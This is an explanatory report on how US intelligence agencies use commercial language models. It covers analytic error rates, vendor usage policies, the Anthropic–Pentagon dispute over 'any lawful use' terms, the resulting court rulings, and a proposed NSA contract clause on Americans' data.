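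An NSA team could spend those 30 days measuring how well a model attacks computer networks without any analyst using it for intelligence work. The red-team exercises with Mythos, by contrast, used the model to test networks. Under a separate June directive on everyday use, intelligence and defense agencies must give their staff the most advanced models without delay and buy from a range of suppliers.

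Kosiba didn't say which models the NSA uses, whether any developer had given it an unreleased one, or whether the voluntary programme had started. In September, the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, spoke about AI for sorting intercepted data largely as a future tool. He said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The public evidence on Mythos therefore concerns hacking and network defence, and doesn't show whether the NSA uses it to analyse foreign communications.

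### Errors and overreliance

Language models sometimes invent facts and write them as fluently as true ones. Fortune (2024) reported that officials considered the technology "young and brittle" and poorly suited to intelligence work, which involves so much deception. A foreign source may be lying, and even an accurate summary of the source's claims can mislead the reader if the model leaves out the original report's warning about the source.

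The risk depends on the task. If a model suggests a poor counterargument, an analyst can easily discard it. An invented detail in a summary is more dangerous because the analyst may have asked for the summary to avoid reading the originals. Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he also wanted it to draft key judgments, which are the conclusions at the top of an assessment and the part busy officials are most likely to read. An analyst who starts from a plausible draft may spend less time considering other explanations.

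The agencies' main response to the risk of model errors is human review. Raman said in 2024 that users had to be able to take a model's output and "validate it for accuracy". Kosiba also promised that people would check and recheck what models produce, but he was talking about compliance with the law rather than accuracy.

Under Ellis's plan, AI would also help compare each draft with tradecraft standards, which require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and consider alternatives. Software could usefully flag judgements that lack a stated level of confidence, but it would have more trouble detecting that a confident, well-sourced judgement is mistaken, especially if the same model wrote the draft.

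How well human review works depends on how often the model errs and how many of its errors reviewers catch. As an invented example, suppose a summary makes 40 factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is about 55%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 15%. If they catch only 30%, because the draft reads well and the deadline is close, the chance is about 43%.

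The published accounts of speeches by Raman, Ellis and Ratcliffe include no error rate, catch rate or comparison with analysts working without AI. That comparison matters because people also misread reports and leave many unread. A model that makes occasional mistakes could still improve an agency's work if it finds an important document that nobody would otherwise have opened.

Writers in the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, also see risks in moving too slowly. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the intelligence community could become obsolete without major changes. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen are enthusiastic about AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets, but they acknowledge its current limitations and call for research and development.

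*AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which policymakers, who can't observe foreign governments themselves, rely on intelligence officers to do it and to interpret what they find. An officer who has a model read the reports delegates part of that job again, and the policymaker has even less chance of noticing a mistake.

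Ratcliffe said that the CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course, because no approach is free of risk. Its ability to correct course on AI-assisted analysis depends on how reliably it notices errors, and it hasn't published figures that would let outsiders judge that.

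## Who decides what the models may be used for

Three kinds of rules limit what a CIA analyst may ask a model to do: the law, the agency's rules and the vendor's usage policy. The law includes the Constitution, statutes and the president's executive orders. The National Security Act of 1947, for example, denies the CIA police powers and any role in internal security. The agency's rules, some of them classified, spell out how to apply the law, including who may search a database and how long the agency may keep what it collects about Americans. The vendor's policy applies only because the agency or its contractor agreed to it.

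Breaking the law can lead to a court case or a congressional inquiry, and inspectors general can investigate breaches of an agency's rules. A vendor can respond to a breach of its usage policy only if it finds out about it. It can then complain, sue over the contract or stop supplying new models.

### What the vendors' terms allow

Anthropic's general usage policy was too strict for much intelligence work, so in 2024 the company wrote exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, these agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The examples it gives are combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy. The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and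 malicious cyber operations still applied.

The terms later loosened. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The CIA's terms aren't public. They may differ, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor its restrictions to government customers by contract.

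OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses on 10 January 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) brought the change to public attention. An OpenAI spokesperson told Verdict that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on securing open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. OpenAI still prohibited using its service to harm people, including by developing or using weapons.

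Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in the institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare* that the language OpenAI kept was vague and left enforcement unclear. Vagueness matters in intelligence work because a summary of a militia commander's movements harms nobody by itself, but an air force might use it to choose a target.

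### The argument for supplying the agencies

The usual argument for supplying the agencies is that hostile governments will use AI for spying whatever American companies do, that better analysis prevents harm, and that a careful supplier can influence how the agencies use its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a version of this view, and wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

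Rival governments are interested in these models, as Chinese military researchers showed when they adapted Llama. That is a reason to give American agencies good models, but not a reason for any particular company to supply them, since several could. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks within hours of the president's order against Anthropic. One developer's refusal therefore deprives the agencies of little unless its model is much better than the alternatives. For the same reason, a refusal probably prevents little harm.

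Better analysis can prevent harm, for instance by warning diplomats of an invasion. But the same agencies run covert operations and help select targets, and faster analysis helps with those too. The benefit also depends on the models being reliable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote in February 2026 that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). His main concern was autonomous weapons, but summarising reports is much easier to supervise.

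The evidence that a careful supplier can influence use is mixed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cited a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, so the terms did hinder some customers. Online critics of the Palantir deal had argued that Anthropic's policy couldn't guarantee anything on hardware the company didn't control and couldn't inspect. The California court later partly agreed, finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy at the Pentagon. However, agency lawyers read contracts, and a contractor that ignores the terms risks losing access to new models.

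A supplier has more influence when it is hard to replace. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that the White House began to repair relations with Anthropic because the company's most advanced models were too powerful to ignore. That suggests Anthropic's bargaining power came from its technical lead and could shrink if a competitor that imposed fewer conditions caught up.

### The argument against

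Opponents argue that secrecy prevents outside checks, that the tools make surveillance cheap, and that commercial dependence weakens a developer's caution.

The NSA's history supports the worry about secrecy. For years the agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had approved the programme and congressional committees knew about it, but the public learned of it only in 2013, from Edward Snowden, a former contractor. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. AI could make some abuses easier to catch, because software can log every request but nobody can log what an analyst thinks while reading a file. That wouldn't help outsiders, who can't see the logs.

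The point about cost is stronger. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to compile a profile of one person from scattered records. A million profiles would take 500 analysts a year. If a model could do each one for ten cents, the total would be $100,000. High labour costs used to protect people from this kind of profiling even without a law.

Training data for commercial models often includes personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a commercial model can therefore become a link between that information and surveillance or targeting. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems and personal data out of commercial models.

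Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples of harm are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems used in Gaza. As they acknowledge, these aren't foundation models, the broad class that includes Claude and GPT, so they are better evidence about automated targeting than about commercial chatbots. Removing personal data from training would also do little about personal data in files that an agency gives the model. Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal to separate military systems from commercial models would address that problem, but it would also give up the benefits that supporters expect.

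Commercial dependence is harder to measure. OpenAI removed its military ban about a year and a half before its Pentagon pilot, and Anthropic widened its exceptions as its government business grew. That fits the theory that customers make a developer less cautious, although a company could also relax its rules because it had learned more about the work. In 2026 Anthropic lost Pentagon business because it refused to give up its last two limits. O'Brien and Toropin noted that it could afford to lose the contract. The threat to its other customers was more serious, and a smaller company might have given in.

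### Anthropic's two conditions

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language, "any lawful use".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought the law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible. He said Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

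Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court's account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he said he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that one threat treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

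The next day, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Those already using Claude, including in classified settings, had six months to phase it out, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026). Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The company received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

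### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The government's broadest argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should make military decisions, because they are democratically accountable for them and technology executives are not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the Pentagon wanted Claude only for lawful purposes, and he called claims that the department was interested in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons a false narrative.

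Officials also feared that Claude might fail at a critical moment. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Maduro. Thayer (2026) made a similar case from outside the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

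The CIA made a narrower argument. In his April speech, Ellis warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what the CIA could do with AI, and said the agency wanted several vendors so it would stay free to operate. Defense One noted that he did not name Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that private companies have no role in operational decisions and that the two conditions concerned "high-level usage areas". The company said that, as far as it knew, the conditions had never affected a government mission. It also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon switched to another vendor. The court found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked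 about.

The argument from democratic authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier, since companies often refuse contract terms and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. The government has a stronger argument about the real-time exceptions, because an officer who has to telephone a company during an emergency depends on that company's judgement, even if Anthropic meant the call to loosen its own rule.

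Ellis's argument holds up best, although "whims" is an odd word for two written conditions. A sole supplier can change its policy, go bankrupt or fall out with the president. In June the government's own export order, not a refusal by Anthropic, cut off the NSA's access to Mythos 5. Using several vendors reduces all these risks and doesn't require a blacklist.

### Two court rulings under two statutes

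The courts reached different results partly because Hegseth had invoked two laws. One of them, Section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin in California held on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic didn't meet that definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. Lin blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

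On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government under section 4713. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read section 4713 as covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive.

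Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version of its models through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on old versions forever. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside words such as "sabotage", meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not open enforcement of a written restriction. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That risk is a serious problem for other vendors, because almost every commercial model is trained to refuse some requests. Still, the majority was right that a developer controls what the next version of its model will do.

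On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Many outside groups had backed the company, including two civil liberties organisations, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (*Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026)). Anthropic wants to keep supplying the military, subject to conditions, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues would keep commercial models out of military systems.

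The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon's designation stands, but the August ruling leaves the CIA free to buy from Anthropic.

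### Two hard cases

Suppose the NSA lawfully intercepts a foreign official's email, and some of the messages are to or from Americans. US law allows this in many circumstances without a warrant for each American. Agency rules then limit how staff may search, keep and share the Americans' side of the correspondence. Under "any lawful use", a model could do whatever those rules permit. An outsider might not know what they permit, and the phone records programme shows that the government's lawyers can be wrong about it.

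Anthropic's condition would probably allow Claude to summarise the official's correspondence, since the company supports lawful foreign intelligence. It would probably forbid running Claude over the whole archive to compile a file on every American in it. It is unclear whether it would allow a search for 5,000 Americans who had written to suspected foreign agents, because there is no agreed number of people that counts as "mass". The agency would have to interpret the word itself or ask Anthropic about a secret programme.

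The two positions differ more sharply on location data, which phone apps collect and brokers sell. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, but the case didn't involve data for sale. Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could assemble such data into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

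An "any lawful use" contract would let an agency do this with a model as long as its lawyers considered it legal. Anthropic's condition would prohibit it, which adds protection that the law may not provide. But a vendor's limit is an awkward way to get that protection, because Anthropic can restrict only Claude, and the agency could give the same data to another company's model, or to Llama. Congress could restrict the purchases for every agency and vendor. Supporters of vendor limits can fairly reply that Congress hasn't acted, and that a company needn't take part in the meantime.

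### The clause in the NSA contract

According to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder, a contract for Anthropic to supply the NSA was being finalised with a clause barring the model from processing Americans' data and without the "any lawful use" term. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, approved the arrangement, and officials wanted to use it as a template for other companies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told Axios that agencies seek carve-outs like this when they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

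As described, the clause is stricter than Anthropic's own condition because it omits the word "mass". Read literally, it would forbid summarising a single foreign email that includes an American's reply. It could also hinder the defence of US networks, which hold a lot of Americans' data. The actual wording may include exceptions for both.

Anthropic would find it very hard to verify compliance, because it probably couldn't see the NSA's prompts. The engineers it reportedly placed inside the NSA might notice a violation, but secrecy rules would stop them from describing it to colleagues without the necessary clearance. The NSA could give Anthropic regular counts of blocked requests, or have its inspector general audit the logs and certify the result. Either would be better than nothing, but Anthropic would still be relying on the agency's own account.

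Even an honest NSA might not know whether it was complying, because an email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency gives the model a million messages, 2% of which contain Americans' data, and a filter catches 95% of those. The model would still process 1,000 messages that the clause forbids, and the filter's records wouldn't show which ones.
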